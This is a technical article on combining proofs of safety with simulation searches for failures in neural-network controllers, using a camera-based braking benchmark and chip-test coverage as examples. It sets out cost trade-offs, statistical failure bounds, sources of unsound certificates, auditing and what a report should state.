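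When failures are common, the factor can be much smaller than $w$. On the braking benchmark, excluding the 2,669 certified cells cuts the number of runs to at most 61% of the original. Excluding all 6,536 cells that Akinwande and colleagues certified cuts it to below 4%, because nearly every start left in the sample fails and the outcomes therefore vary little.

Proofs of failure also help here, although they are no use to someone looking for a first failure. Let $\ell$ be the share of the initial set that certainly fails, $u$ the share that is neither certified nor certain to fail, and $r = p - \ell$ the failing share within $u$. Sampling only from the undecided part gives a variance of $r(u-r)/N$. On the braking benchmark, the two stopping-distance formulas alone leave $u = 29.3\%$, and $r$ can be at most 2.4%, since the cells with failures cover 34.6% of the initial set. Applying the formulas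 first therefore takes about 3% of the runs needed to reach the same variance by sampling the whole initial set, and it requires no bounds on the network.

### Why a guided search probably gains less

A falsifier guided by robustness doesn't spread its runs evenly. If it would take $N$ runs to find a failure, and a share $g$ of them would start in certified cells, then excluding those cells saves at most about $gN$ runs. For a random search, $g = s$ and $N = 1/p$, so the limit is again $s/p$.

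Both $g$ and $N$ should be smaller for a guided search. Such a search soon moves away from cells with a wide safety margin, which are also the easiest to certify, so the proofs mostly exclude cells where it would have run few simulations anyway.

Suppose a guided search finds the one-in-a-million failure in 2,000 runs. It spreads the first 100 evenly over the initial set and spends the other 1,900 in low-margin areas that the verifier could not certify. If 90% of the initial set is certified, the certificates save about 90 of the first 100 runs. At 10 s per run, that saves 15 minutes, compared with a saving of 104 days for random search.

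This is an inference from how the two methods work, and it fails in some cases. For example, a search can get stuck in a region where every run passes close to an obstacle but none hits it. Certifying that region would force the search to move elsewhere and could save most of its runs, if the bounds were tight enough to prove safety with such small margins.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) provide some evidence on how small $N$ can get. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, they give a language model the names of a system's inputs and outputs and the results of earlier runs, then simulate the input it proposes next. They tested this on 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification and falsification tools. On 14 of them, the method needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically found a failure in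 the first simulation, so a certificate could not have shortened those searches.

One of these requirements is that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The car always starts at rest, and the search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, so certified cells here would be boxes of inputs instead of starting states. Full throttle throughout, with no braking, reaches 120.2. Releasing the throttle after the third setting lowers the peak in those 20 seconds to 119.6, which meets the requirement. The failing inputs therefore probably fill only a tiny corner of the ten-dimensional space, and the saving estimated from $s/p$ would be enormous, even though anyone who knows that the throttle increases speed would try that corner first.

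A network verifier can also help a guided search without certifying anything. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds a neural network from a dataset and searches that network for counterexamples, using either gradient-based attacks or a verifier. Time spent on this search leaves less time for certificates.

It would be easy to measure $g$ directly from the log of a finished search by looking up each starting state in the list of certified cells and counting the matches. The pruning experiment by Tsujio and colleagues would be a natural place for this count, but they report running times and numbers of failures, not where the unpruned search started its runs.

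### Which analysis to run first

Most cells can be settled either by a simulation that finds a failure or by bounds that prove there is none. Running the right analysis first often makes the other unnecessary.

Suppose analysis A settles a cell with probability $a$ at cost $c_A$, and analysis B settles it with probability $b$ at cost $c_B$. If A goes first, B has to run only when A fails, so the expected cost is $c_A + (1-a)\,c_B$. In the other order it is $c_B + (1-b)\,c_A$. The first is smaller when

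$$\frac{a}{c_A} > \frac{b}{c_B}.$$

The analysis with the higher chance of settling a cell per second of running time should therefore run first. With more than two analyses, each later one's chance must be calculated from the cells that the earlier ones left open, because a method that certifies many cells adds nothing if a faster one has already certified them.

The chance that simulation settles a cell is the share of cells that contain a failure, times the chance of finding a failure in such a cell. Simulating first is therefore right when failures are common and runs are fast. Otherwise, it may be better to certify first.

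### What it took to settle the braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each of the 10,000 cells, or 50 million in all, and found failures in 3,463 cells. They tried to certify the rest by marking cells on a grid. Bounding one control step at a time certified none of them. Bounding two steps together certified 384 cells, and bounding three certified 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

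The single-step version failed even for cars almost 60 m away and barely moving because of rounding to whole cells. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step, but rounding can place it a whole 60 cm cell closer each time.

A slower controller reduces this problem because the car moves further between two roundings. With 10 control steps per second instead of 20, Cai and colleagues certified 5,739 cells, left 740 undecided, and found failures in 3,521. With 5 steps per second, they certified 6,035, left 348 undecided, and found failures in 3,617. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 steps per second.) Slower control also caused a few more crashes. These certificates hold only for the slower controllers, so they help only if the engineer is willing to deploy one.

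Akinwande and colleagues also ran 5,000 random simulations per cell and added a targeted search with 4,000 samples and five rounds. They found failures in 3,464 cells and certified the other 6,536 in 1,043 GPU-hours on the NVIDIA H100, a fast GPU. They compare this with the 374 GPU-hours that Cai and colleagues reported earlier, but that figure is for the controller with 10 steps per second and adds up times from machines with different hardware, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient.

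The later study settled over 80% of the cells in the first 160 GPU-hours, or about 1.2 GPU-minutes per cell. The remaining 20% took another 880 GPU-hours, or about 26 GPU-minutes per cell. About 1,030 GPU-hours went to the 3,868 cells that the earlier study had left open. Only one of those cells contained a failure, which a simulation found.

The two studies simulated every cell. If they had certified first, they could have skipped 5,000 runs in each certified cell. The table shows how long a simulation would have to take for certifying first to save time. The rows overlap, and the first row uses only the physical limit on how far a car can roll.

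| Cells | Number | GPU-hours | Simulations skipped | Break-even time per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by physics alone | 3,776 | almost none | 18.9 million | almost zero |
| Certified in both studies | 2,669 | under 10 | 13.3 million | under 2.7 ms |
| All certified cells | 6,536 | 1,043 | 32.7 million | 115 ms |
| Last 20% to be settled | about 2,000 | 880 | about 10 million | 317 ms |

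The actual simulations were much faster than most of these break-even times. Outside the 3,868 difficult cells, Akinwande and colleagues used about 13 GPU-hours for 6,132 cells. If that total includes the simulations, 5,000 runs took at most 7.6 seconds per cell, or 1.5 ms each. At that speed, another 5,000 runs in each of the difficult cells would have taken at most about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 1,030 for the proofs. For a random search that stops at its first failure, 1,043 GPU-hours of certification would save time overall only if failures filled less than about one part in four billion of the initial set, so the reason to certify is the guarantee.

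Both studies simulated first, which is consistent with the ordering rule. Simulation settled 34.6% of the cells, and the bounds settled the other 65.4% at an average of 574 seconds each. Given those figures, simulating first is faster if it takes less than about 300 seconds per cell, and it took at most 7.6. With the same times per cell, certifying first would have been faster if fewer than about 1.3% of the cells had contained a failure. It would also have been faster with a simulator that takes 10 seconds per run, since 5,000 runs would then take almost 14 hours per cell.

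But the stopping-distance formulas should have been applied before either. They certify 3,776 cells in almost no time and also identify about 3,300 cells that contain a start from which even full braking fails. This leaves about 2,900 cells whose outcome depends on the network, of which about 150 (5%) contain a failure. Simulation is still the right next step for these cells, but by a smaller margin.

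By the same rule, the later analyses may be in the wrong order. The published procedure tries symbolic analysis before backward analysis, but symbolic analysis settled only 3 cells, while backward analysis settled 3,774. Akinwande and colleagues don't report the time for each, but they describe symbolic analysis as computationally demanding, so it should probably run last.

On the colour version of the benchmark, it took 550 GPU-hours to certify 4,677 cells and find failures in another 3,498. Of the remaining 1,825 cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. The whole benchmark is estimated to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if these last cells are as difficult as in the grayscale version.

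The computing time needed for certification also depends heavily on the type of network. Akinwande and colleagues gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the colour benchmark, starting from the same block of cells. They certified 120 cells for a small convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels in fixed patterns, but only 10 for a larger attention-based network, which can relate any two parts of the image. At 5,000 runs per cell, the break-even time per simulation is about 60 ms for the small network and 700 ms for the larger one. The larger network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm against 38 cm, so choosing a network that is easy to certify can mean accepting worse perception.

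### Removing unreachable targets from chip tests

Chip designers face a similar problem. They keep a list of situations, called *bins*, that their tests should produce at least once, such as encryption in a certain mode with a 256-bit key. After thousands of random tests, some bins remain empty. A bin may be empty either because the right test is hard to find or because the chip can never reach that situation, and in the second case every simulation aimed at it is wasted.

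Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, used proofs to remove such bins from the search. They worked on the AES encryption unit and the Entropy Source unit, which supplies random numbers, in the open-source OpenTitan chip. A first round of 20 guided simulations filled some of the empty bins. A formal verification tool then checked each remaining bin before a second round of 20 simulations.

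| | AES | Entropy Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bins in total | 271 | 2,277 |
| Empty after 3,000 and 10,000 random tests | 44 | 202 |
| Filled in the first round | 14 | 42 |
| Checked by the formal tool | 30 | 160 |
| Proved unreachable and removed | 2 | 10 |
| Proved reachable | 22 | 94 |
| Undecided and kept | 6 | 56 |
| Filled in the second round | 20 | 93 |
| Median time per formal check | 11 s | 19 s |
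| Average time per simulation | 148 s | 719 s |

As with controllers, only a complete proof removes anything from the search. The proofs removed 6 to 7% of the bins, but each check took much less time than a simulation. Based on median times, finding one unreachable bin took about 170 seconds of checking on AES and 310 seconds on Entropy Source. Removing that bin saves time if the search would otherwise have spent more than 1.1 simulations on it for AES, or 0.4 for Entropy Source.

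With only 20 simulations, removing the unreachable bins probably didn't save as much time as the checks took. If the second round had divided its simulations evenly among the bins, the unreachable ones would have received about 1.3 simulations in total on each unit. Those would have taken 200 seconds on AES and 900 on Entropy Source, while all the checks took roughly 340 and 3,100 seconds. By this estimate, the removal saves time overall after about 35 simulations on AES and 70 on Entropy Source. It becomes more valuable as the search goes on, because unreachable bins make up a growing share of the empty ones as the reachable bins fill up. After the second round, 2 of the 10 bins still empty on AES were unreachable.

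Even this may overstate the saving, because a simulation aimed at an unreachable bin can still fill other bins. In the second round, 17 of the 20 bins filled on AES and 76 of the 93 filled on Entropy Source came from simulations aimed at a different bin.

The second round filled more bins than the first, but the removal may not be the reason. The search also had information from the formal checks about which bins were reachable and what made them difficult, and it could learn from the first 20 results. Liu and colleagues did not run the original search again after the removal, and they point out that they can't separate these effects. They did rerun the second round without the part of the score that uses the formal results. This filled 21 bins instead of 20 on AES, and 74 instead of 93 on Entropy Source. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

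### How to test whether certificates help

The clearest test of how much search certificates save is to run the same searcher with and without them. Christakis and colleagues did this for ordinary programs when they measured how their guidance affected a test generator. Such comparisons seem to be rare for controllers. Tsujio and colleagues made one in the main experiment with RampoNN, where they ran S-TaLiRo with and without pruning and compared the total running time.

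Three features of that experiment make the result hard to generalise. The version without pruning had to search every branch sequence separately, and part of its slowness came from working through up to a million of them. An engineer looking for one failure would not do this. RampoNN also takes the trained model of the physical system as given, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to create the model's training data and train it. Tsujio and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, although S-TaLiRo searches at random.

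A fairer test would give both versions the same total time on the same hardware, including the verifier's time, which a count of simulations leaves out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a similar problem in the 2019 ARCH-COMP competition, where the most successful tool needed a single simulation on some benchmarks, but only after training. The survey recommends that the competition also compare running times.

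If the splitting uses its own simulations, like the 1,000 runs Geng and colleagues used for their Gaussian process, the searcher without certificates should also receive the results of those simulations. Otherwise the certificates may get credit for information that came from them.

The test also needs more repeats than is usual. In a random search, the number of runs to the first failure varies so much that its standard deviation is about as large as its average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that certificates shorten the search by a factor $R$, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

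$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

repeats. For a search that becomes twice as fast, this is 33. With ten repeats, the smallest speed-up that the test would reliably detect is a factor of about 3.5.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) reports that ARCH-COMP has used ten repeats since 2022, down from 50. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of how often a method succeeds. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a tool that found a failure in seven of ten repeats has a 95% confidence interval for its success rate from 42% to 93%. A tool that succeeded in all ten gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which is too narrow, because a tool with a 75% success rate still has a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

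Averages over successful repeats, which both of these papers report, can also mislead. A method that finds a failure in only three repeats out of ten, after 100 runs on average, looks faster than one that always finds a failure after 400. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* avoids this by also plotting survival functions, which show the share of repeats that have found no failure after each number of runs. For a test of certificates, the horizontal axis should show total time, so that the curve for the certified version stays flat while the verifier is working.

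Finally, the failures have to be rare. On a system like the braking benchmark, where one run in three fails, both versions finish almost immediately, so the verifier's running time determines which is faster. A good test would make failures rarer in steps, for example by raising the speed that counts as a violation, and measure where the two curves cross. With random search, they should cross near $p = st/C$. Repeating the test with a guided searcher would show how much of the predicted saving remains.

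## What the combined result guarantees and how it can go wrong

An engineer who has finished the proofs and the search has certified cells, failing runs and a region without a proof. These support different claims:

- **Certified cells:** no run that starts in them violates the safety property, for the certified model, the stated range of disturbances and the stated horizon.
- **Failing runs:** each one really happens in the simulator that produced it.
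- **The uncertified region:** no proof covers it, however long the search has gone on without finding a failure there.

A failing run in a simulator may be impossible in the physical system, for example because it depends on an image that no real camera would take. The failure may also result from rounding error, so Akinwande and colleagues recompute every failing run in higher-precision arithmetic before they count its cell as falsified.

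The combined result proves the controller safe from every starting state only if the certified cells cover the whole initial set. If they miss 0.1% of it, every failure may lie in that 0.1%. The controller can also be unsafe when every cell has been decided. The grayscale braking benchmark has no undecided cells, but 3,464 of its 10,000 cells contain a failure.

One failing run in a cell rules out a certificate for the whole cell, and the engineer has no proof for any smaller part of it. She can split the cell and try to certify the pieces, but until then she has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. If the car's software hands control to the network only in certified cells, it decides by looking up the cell, so it can't distinguish the safe states in a falsified cell from the failing ones. The software also has to allow for measurement error. If the speed is known only to within 0.2 m/s, every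 cell within 0.2 m/s of the measured speed has to be certified before the network can take control.

### How likely a failure still is

For the uncertified region, the engineer can still bound the probability of failure. This requires the *operating distribution*, which describes how often each starting state and each sequence of disturbances occurs in use. As before, $w$ is the probability that a run starts in the uncertified region. If a run starting there fails with probability $q$, the total failure probability is

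$$p = w\,q.$$

Now draw $N$ independent runs from the operating distribution within the uncertified region. The probability that none of them fails is $(1-q)^N$. If $q$ were larger than $1-\delta^{1/N}$, this probability would be below $\delta$. After $N$ runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

$$p \le w\left(1-\delta^{1/N}\right).$$

With $w = 0.1$, $N = 3{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.0001. Without certificates, $w$ is 1, and reaching the same bound takes about 30,000 runs.

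The confidence level describes the procedure. If the true failure probability were above 0.0001, fewer than one in twenty such batches would contain no failure. An engineer therefore must not discard a batch with a failure and draw another. If each batch has a 5% chance of containing no failure, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty batches will contain none. After one failure in 3,000 runs, the engineer should report the corresponding higher bound of about 0.00016.

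The bound uses the probability $w$, which can differ greatly from the region's share of the volume. Uncertified cells might fill 10% of the initial set, but if they contain the short distances and high speeds that are common in fog, 30% of real encounters might start there. The bound would then be 0.0003.

In practice, $w$ usually has to be estimated from records. If 200 of 2,000 recorded starts lie in the uncertified region, the estimate is 0.1. To keep 95% confidence overall, the engineer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for $w$ and 2.5% for the random runs. The upper limit on $w$ is then about 0.114, and the bound is $0.114 \times 0.00123 \approx 0.00014$. The records may also contain starts outside the initial set. Neither the proofs nor the runs cover those, so their probability has to be added to the bound.

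A small failure probability doesn't mean that every starting state is safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but they proved with their tool that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain winds that seldom occur in random runs could make it fail.

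### Why the runs of a guided search do not count

The derivation assumes that every run has the same chance $q$ of failing, independently of the others. A guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose each new run. It might place 2,900 of its 3,000 runs in a region where only 1% of real runs start, and those runs provide no evidence about the other 99%. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes what to conclude from an unsuccessful search as an important open question, and explains that these searches are fast because they sample selectively.

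An engineer who wants the bound therefore needs a separate random batch. It makes sense to run the guided search first, since any failure it finds makes the batch unnecessary until someone repairs the controller. The batch should also come after the last split, because both $w$ and the region to sample depend on the final partition.

The runs don't have to be drawn from the region as a whole. The engineer can also give each cell a number of runs $n_i$ proportional to its probability and draw them at random within the cell. If $q_i$ is the failure probability in cell $i$, the chance of seeing no failure is

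$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i} \le (1-q)^N,$$

because the logarithm is concave. The bound remains valid, and no cell with a substantial probability goes untested.

### Other ways to combine proofs with statistics

The certificates alone limit the failure probability to at most $w$, without any simulation. If the analysis has also proved that some cells always fail, the probability of starting in one of them is a lower limit on the failure probability. Shmarov and Zuliani's *ProbReach* is a tool that analyzes systems with random parameters either formally or statistically. The formal approach gives absolute guarantees, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The statistical approach gives weaker guarantees, but the amount of computation doesn't depend on that number. Likewise, the number of cells to certify here grows with the number of state variables, but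 the number of random runs in the bound doesn't.

An analyst can also apply formal methods to the random samples. She computes guaranteed bounds on each sample's run instead of simulating it in ordinary arithmetic, and counts the sample as a failure unless the bounds prove it safe. The resulting upper limit also accounts for rounding. Each sample has a fixed starting state and fixed disturbances, so its bounds start from a single point and should stay much tighter than those for a cell.

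Statistical limits can require an enormous number of samples when the method doesn't account for how rare failures are. A table in *ProbReach* (2014) lists about 230 billion samples for an interval that extends 0.000005 on either side of the estimate, at 99.999% confidence. In one row, the estimated probability is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0.000005. If no sample reached the target state there, the formula for batches without failures would give the same upper limit with about 2.3 million samples.

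Part-X also partitions the search space, but it relies on statistics alone. It samples each region, fits a separate Gaussian process there, and calculates the lowest value of

$$\mu(x) - z\,\sigma(x)$$

over the region, where $\mu$ is the predicted robustness, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $z$ depends on the chosen confidence. If this value is above zero, the algorithm classifies the region as satisfying the property and stops splitting it. It classifies a region as violating the property if the corresponding upper value is below zero. The output is an estimate of the probability that failures exist and of the volume they fill.

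Part-X requires only a simulator, so it works for systems that no verifier can analyse. But a region that it classifies as satisfying is not certified. Suppose ten samples have a robustness of about 0.5 and the standard deviation is at most 0.1 everywhere. With $z = 1.96$ the lower confidence bound is about 0.3, so the region passes, even if a thin strip between the samples fails. Such regions should stay in the search, perhaps with fewer runs.

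### Bounds that come from samples

A certificate is only as reliable as the bounds it depends on, and some published pipelines estimate part of those bounds. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) replaces the neural network controller of a taxiing aircraft with a linear formula in each cell. It then adds an error range based on the largest and smallest observed differences between the formula and the network.

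ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then used two network verifiers to check these ranges. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers ran out of time or crashed, even with up to 12 hours allowed for one of them. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the verifier found an input whose error was about 5% larger than the range allowed. They widened all the ranges by 10% and repeated the analysis, which lowered the certified share of the state space from 84% to 83%. This seems a sensible repair, but the 10% is still a guess for the cells the verifiers couldn't decide.

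If a sampled limit is the largest error among 1,000 random states, the error at another random state has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. A run passes through many states, so the chance of exceeding the limit at least once can be higher. The calculation also doesn't bound how far the error can exceed the limit.

The warning sign is any bound described as an estimate, an observed maximum or an assumption, such as the unreported model error in RampoNN. The remedy is to prove the bound with a verifier. If the verifier can't prove it for a cell, that cell belongs in the uncertified region.

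### Rounding errors

The mathematics of bound propagation assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and use 64-bit arithmetic only for the final tests of whether a bound is above or below zero. They say they don't claim soundness against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds, but they record where 32-bit and 64-bit results differ.

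Rounding has little effect on the braking benchmark's equations of motion. At distances between 32 and 64 m, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.004 mm apart. Even if every rounding error over 238 steps went in the same direction, the final distance would change by less than 2 mm. Rounding errors inside the networks are harder to bound, because each output combines sums of hundreds of terms over several layers.

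Certificates with a tiny margin, such as a lower bound of 0.001 mm on the distance, are suspect because rounding may have decided the result. The rigorous remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each operation. Using 64-bit arithmetic to recompute the cells with the smallest margins takes less effort and will expose many errors, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

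### Violations between time steps

Many analyses check the property only at the model's time steps. This is harmless in the braking benchmark because the distance to the obstacle never increases, so a car that reaches the obstacle between two steps will not have moved back from it by the next step.

Collision avoidance is different because a violation can occur between checks. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 200 m/s and the analysis checks their separation once per second. They could be 100 m apart at one check, collide half a second later, and be 100 m apart again at the next. If the required separation is 50 m, the analysis finds no violation.

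One remedy is to compute a set that contains every state reached during the step. A simpler one is to require more separation at the checks. No moment is more than half a second from a check, and the separation changes by at most 100 m in that time. Requiring at least 150 m at every check therefore guarantees at least 50 m throughout.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use the first remedy. Their linear formula is meant to hold only in a limited region around each cell, so they check that the states stay inside that region throughout the step. If any state leaves it, they enlarge the region and repeat the calculation.

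As on the braking benchmark, controllers that act less often were easier to certify. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could certify 90% of the state space at a fixed rate of 1 command per second, 76% at 10 commands per second, and none at 100, so the report has to state the rate. Simulations with the same time step as the analysis miss the same violations between steps that the analysis misses. Only a simulator with a finer step can show them.

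### A model that differs from the real system

When a learned model replaces the camera, the certificates cover only the images that the model can produce. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. The only benchmark in which they settled every cell uses a poor camera model. That model, a grayscale image generator by Cai, Fan and Bak, scores 0.449 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, compared with 0.713 for a newer model that Akinwande and colleagues trained for the same task. The older generator reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure.

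The certificates also cover only the conditions that the camera model represents. In the colour version, the only condition that varies is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. This makes the claim easy to understand, but it leaves out rain and snow, and the training images come from a single simulated town. The model used by Geng and colleagues has no such variation and produces only one image for each state. This helps keep the bounds tight, but the certificates don't cover any change in lighting.

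In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the image generator for the taxiing aircraft has two extra inputs for variation between images. After seeing the first verification results, the researchers reduced the range of each input from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the edges often contained artefacts. The guarantee therefore excludes 36% of the original combinations of these two inputs. The change was reasonable, and the researchers checked that the generator still matched its training images about as well. But a choice made after seeing the results should still be reported, because a smaller range can also turn an undecided cell into a certified one.

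The check finds the closest image the generator can produce for each training image. It can reveal missing parts of the runway markings, but only in images like those collected, which came from a 200 m stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

A camera model can produce images close to the real ones and still lead to different behaviour if the controller reacts to the small differences. Geng and colleagues trained two camera models for MountainCar, and also penalised one of them when its images led to the wrong command. The model without the penalty had a slightly lower image error, but its runs deviated from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for the other. On their braking system, the better model still deviated by 4.45%.

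A model should therefore be tested in the closed loop, by comparing complete runs that use the model with runs that use real images. If the car's paths differ by up to 40 cm, a certificate that leaves 10 cm to the obstacle does not rule out a collision by the real car. The certified margin needs to be larger than the observed difference. Because that difference is measured on a sample of runs, the claim about the real system remains statistical even though the proof about the model is exact.

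### Disturbances beyond the certified range

Bound propagation needs a limited range of disturbances, so when wind or sensor noise follows a normal distribution, analysts cut it off, commonly at three standard deviations. A single draw exceeds this limit only 0.27% of the time. Over 20 steps, however, the probability that at least one draw does is

$$1 - 0.9973^{20} \approx 5.3\%.$$

Over the 238 steps of the braking benchmark it would be 47%.

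Let $\varepsilon$ be this probability. The certificates no longer cover all runs that start in certified cells, so the total failure probability is at most $wq + (1-w)\varepsilon$. With $w = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.053$, the extra term is about 0.048, far larger than the earlier bound of 0.0001, which no longer applies.

Moving the limit to four standard deviations reduces $\varepsilon$ to 0.13%, and moving it to five reduces $\varepsilon$ to 0.001%. But a wider range loosens the bounds, so fewer cells pass.

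Sampling can often solve the problem with less effort. Treat a run as unproved if it starts in an uncertified cell or contains a disturbance outside the certified range. The probability of such a run is

$$w + (1-w)\,\varepsilon \approx 0.147.$$

If the engineer draws all 3,000 random runs from those that no proof covers and none fails, the total failure probability is at most $0.147 \times 0.001$, or about 0.00015. This is only about 50% higher than the bound without the cut-off. To find these runs, she draws the starting state and all the disturbances before simulating, and discards any combination that a proof covers. This works as long as the disturbances don't depend on how the run develops.

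The error is hard to notice when the simulator cuts off its disturbances at the same limit. A limit stated in standard deviations, with no physical reason why larger disturbances can't occur, suggests the error may be present.

### A horizon shorter than the mission

Teuber and colleagues consider guarantees over a few seconds insufficient for many real systems, such as a cruise control that must be safe however long the trip is. Small failure probabilities also add up over time. If each 16-second window of taxiing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a failure, an hour of 225 windows has about a 2.2% chance, assuming the windows are independent and equally risky.

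The existing certificates can sometimes be extended to cover runs of any length. If the computed set at the end of the horizon lies inside the certified region for every certified cell, then every run from a certified cell ends in a state covered by another certificate. The system is then safe for as long as it runs, provided the model and the disturbance range stay the same. In the taxiing analysis with generated images, the computed set of possible states shrinks to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the aircraft stays in that region.

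Teuber and colleagues prove safety without a time limit in another way. They start from a *control envelope*, which is a rule that specifies the permitted actions in each state, together with a proof that any controller following it stays safe forever. The proof includes an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves while it follows the rule. What remains is to show that

$$\text{state in the invariant} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network's action is permitted}.$$

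This involves only one decision by the network, so the bounds don't grow from step to step. Teuber and colleagues analyzed an aircraft collision avoidance network for intruders in level flight. They proved the network safe after two of the eight possible previous instructions to the pilot. After the other six, they found thousands of regions in which it gives an unsafe instruction. In one case, the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

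The method depends on someone having found a suitable envelope, and the largest network they verified had 270 ReLU neurons. The braking network has 700, not counting the two camera networks.

### Why a wrong certificate can be worse than none

Most errors in a combined analysis only waste time, but a wrong certificate makes the search skip a region that contains a failure, so running more simulations won't find it.

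Suppose 1% of all runs start in a cell that the verifier has wrongly certified, and a tenth of these fail. The total failure probability is then 0.001, so a random search over the whole initial set would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within 3,000 runs. If the rest of the system is safe, a search of the uncertified region finds no failures. With $w = 0.1$, the engineer then reports a failure probability of at most 0.0001, which is ten times too low, and she would have done better to search the whole set without the certificates.

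### Auditing the certified cells

A small share of the simulations should therefore start in certified cells. If one of these runs fails within the horizon under permitted disturbances, the certificate does not hold for that simulator. The engineer should then repeat the run in the certified model. If it fails there too, the analysis is unsound, and every cell certified with the same software has to return to the search until someone finds the error. If it doesn't, the simulator and the model differ, and she has to find out how many other cells this affects.

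An audit that finds no failures proves much less. Suppose 300 random runs from the certified region contain no failure. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of the runs that start there fail. The audit would almost certainly detect an error that makes 5% of these runs fail, but it has only a 26% chance of detecting one that affects 0.1%. Supporting a total failure probability of 0.0001 without trusting the proofs would take about 27,000 audit runs, which would cancel the saving from certification. The claim about the certified cells therefore still depends on the proof.

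The check can become much more sensitive if the verifier stores the boxes it computed. Every state of a simulated run should lie inside the box for its time step. If the car leaves its box by 20 cm, the bounds are wrong for that simulator, even if the car stops well short of the obstacle. The engineer can therefore discover the error without waiting for a rare accident. Certificates that come from physical limits alone or from backward analysis may have no boxes for the later steps, in which case she can only check the outcome.

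The choice of simulator determines which errors the audit can find. Running the certified model again can expose programming and rounding errors, but not errors in the camera model. Finding those requires at least some runs with real images or a more detailed simulator. Other runs should use a finer time step, disturbances beyond the cut-off and a longer horizon. A failure under the larger disturbances or longer horizon doesn't refute the proof, because it lies outside the stated conditions, but it shows that those conditions are too narrow for the intended use.

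Some of the audit runs can also target the cells with the smallest margins or use a guided search for failures. These runs are good at finding errors but don't count towards the statistical limit.

If a pipeline simulates first, those simulations can't be used to check its certificates, because any cell in which they found a failure never received one. A better test is to run the verifier on some of the falsified cells, since a sound verifier can't certify any of them. Comparing two verifiers also helps. On the grayscale braking benchmark, the later analysis confirmed every certificate from the earlier one, though both used the same camera model and would share its errors.

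### What a report should state

- The exact version of the controller and of the model, including any learned part, and the data used to train it.
- The initial set, the safety property, the horizon and the control rate, and whether the proof covers the time between steps.
- The range of every disturbance, the reason for its limits, and the probability that a run exceeds them.
- The verifier, its numerical precision, and whether it rounds outwards.
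- Every bound or model error that comes from samples or an assumption instead of a proof.
- The certified, falsified and unresolved shares of the initial set, by volume and by probability in operation, with the source of the operating distribution.
- How much of the certified region is safe because of physical limits alone, whatever the controller does.
- Every failing run, with the starting state and disturbances needed to replay it, and the simulator in which it fails.
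- The search method, its budget, and any cells that received no simulation.
- The size of the separate random batch, the number of failures in it, and the resulting limit with its confidence level.
- The number of audit runs in certified cells, the simulator used, and whether any run failed or left its computed boxes.
- Any change to the property, the ranges or the model that someone made after seeing results.
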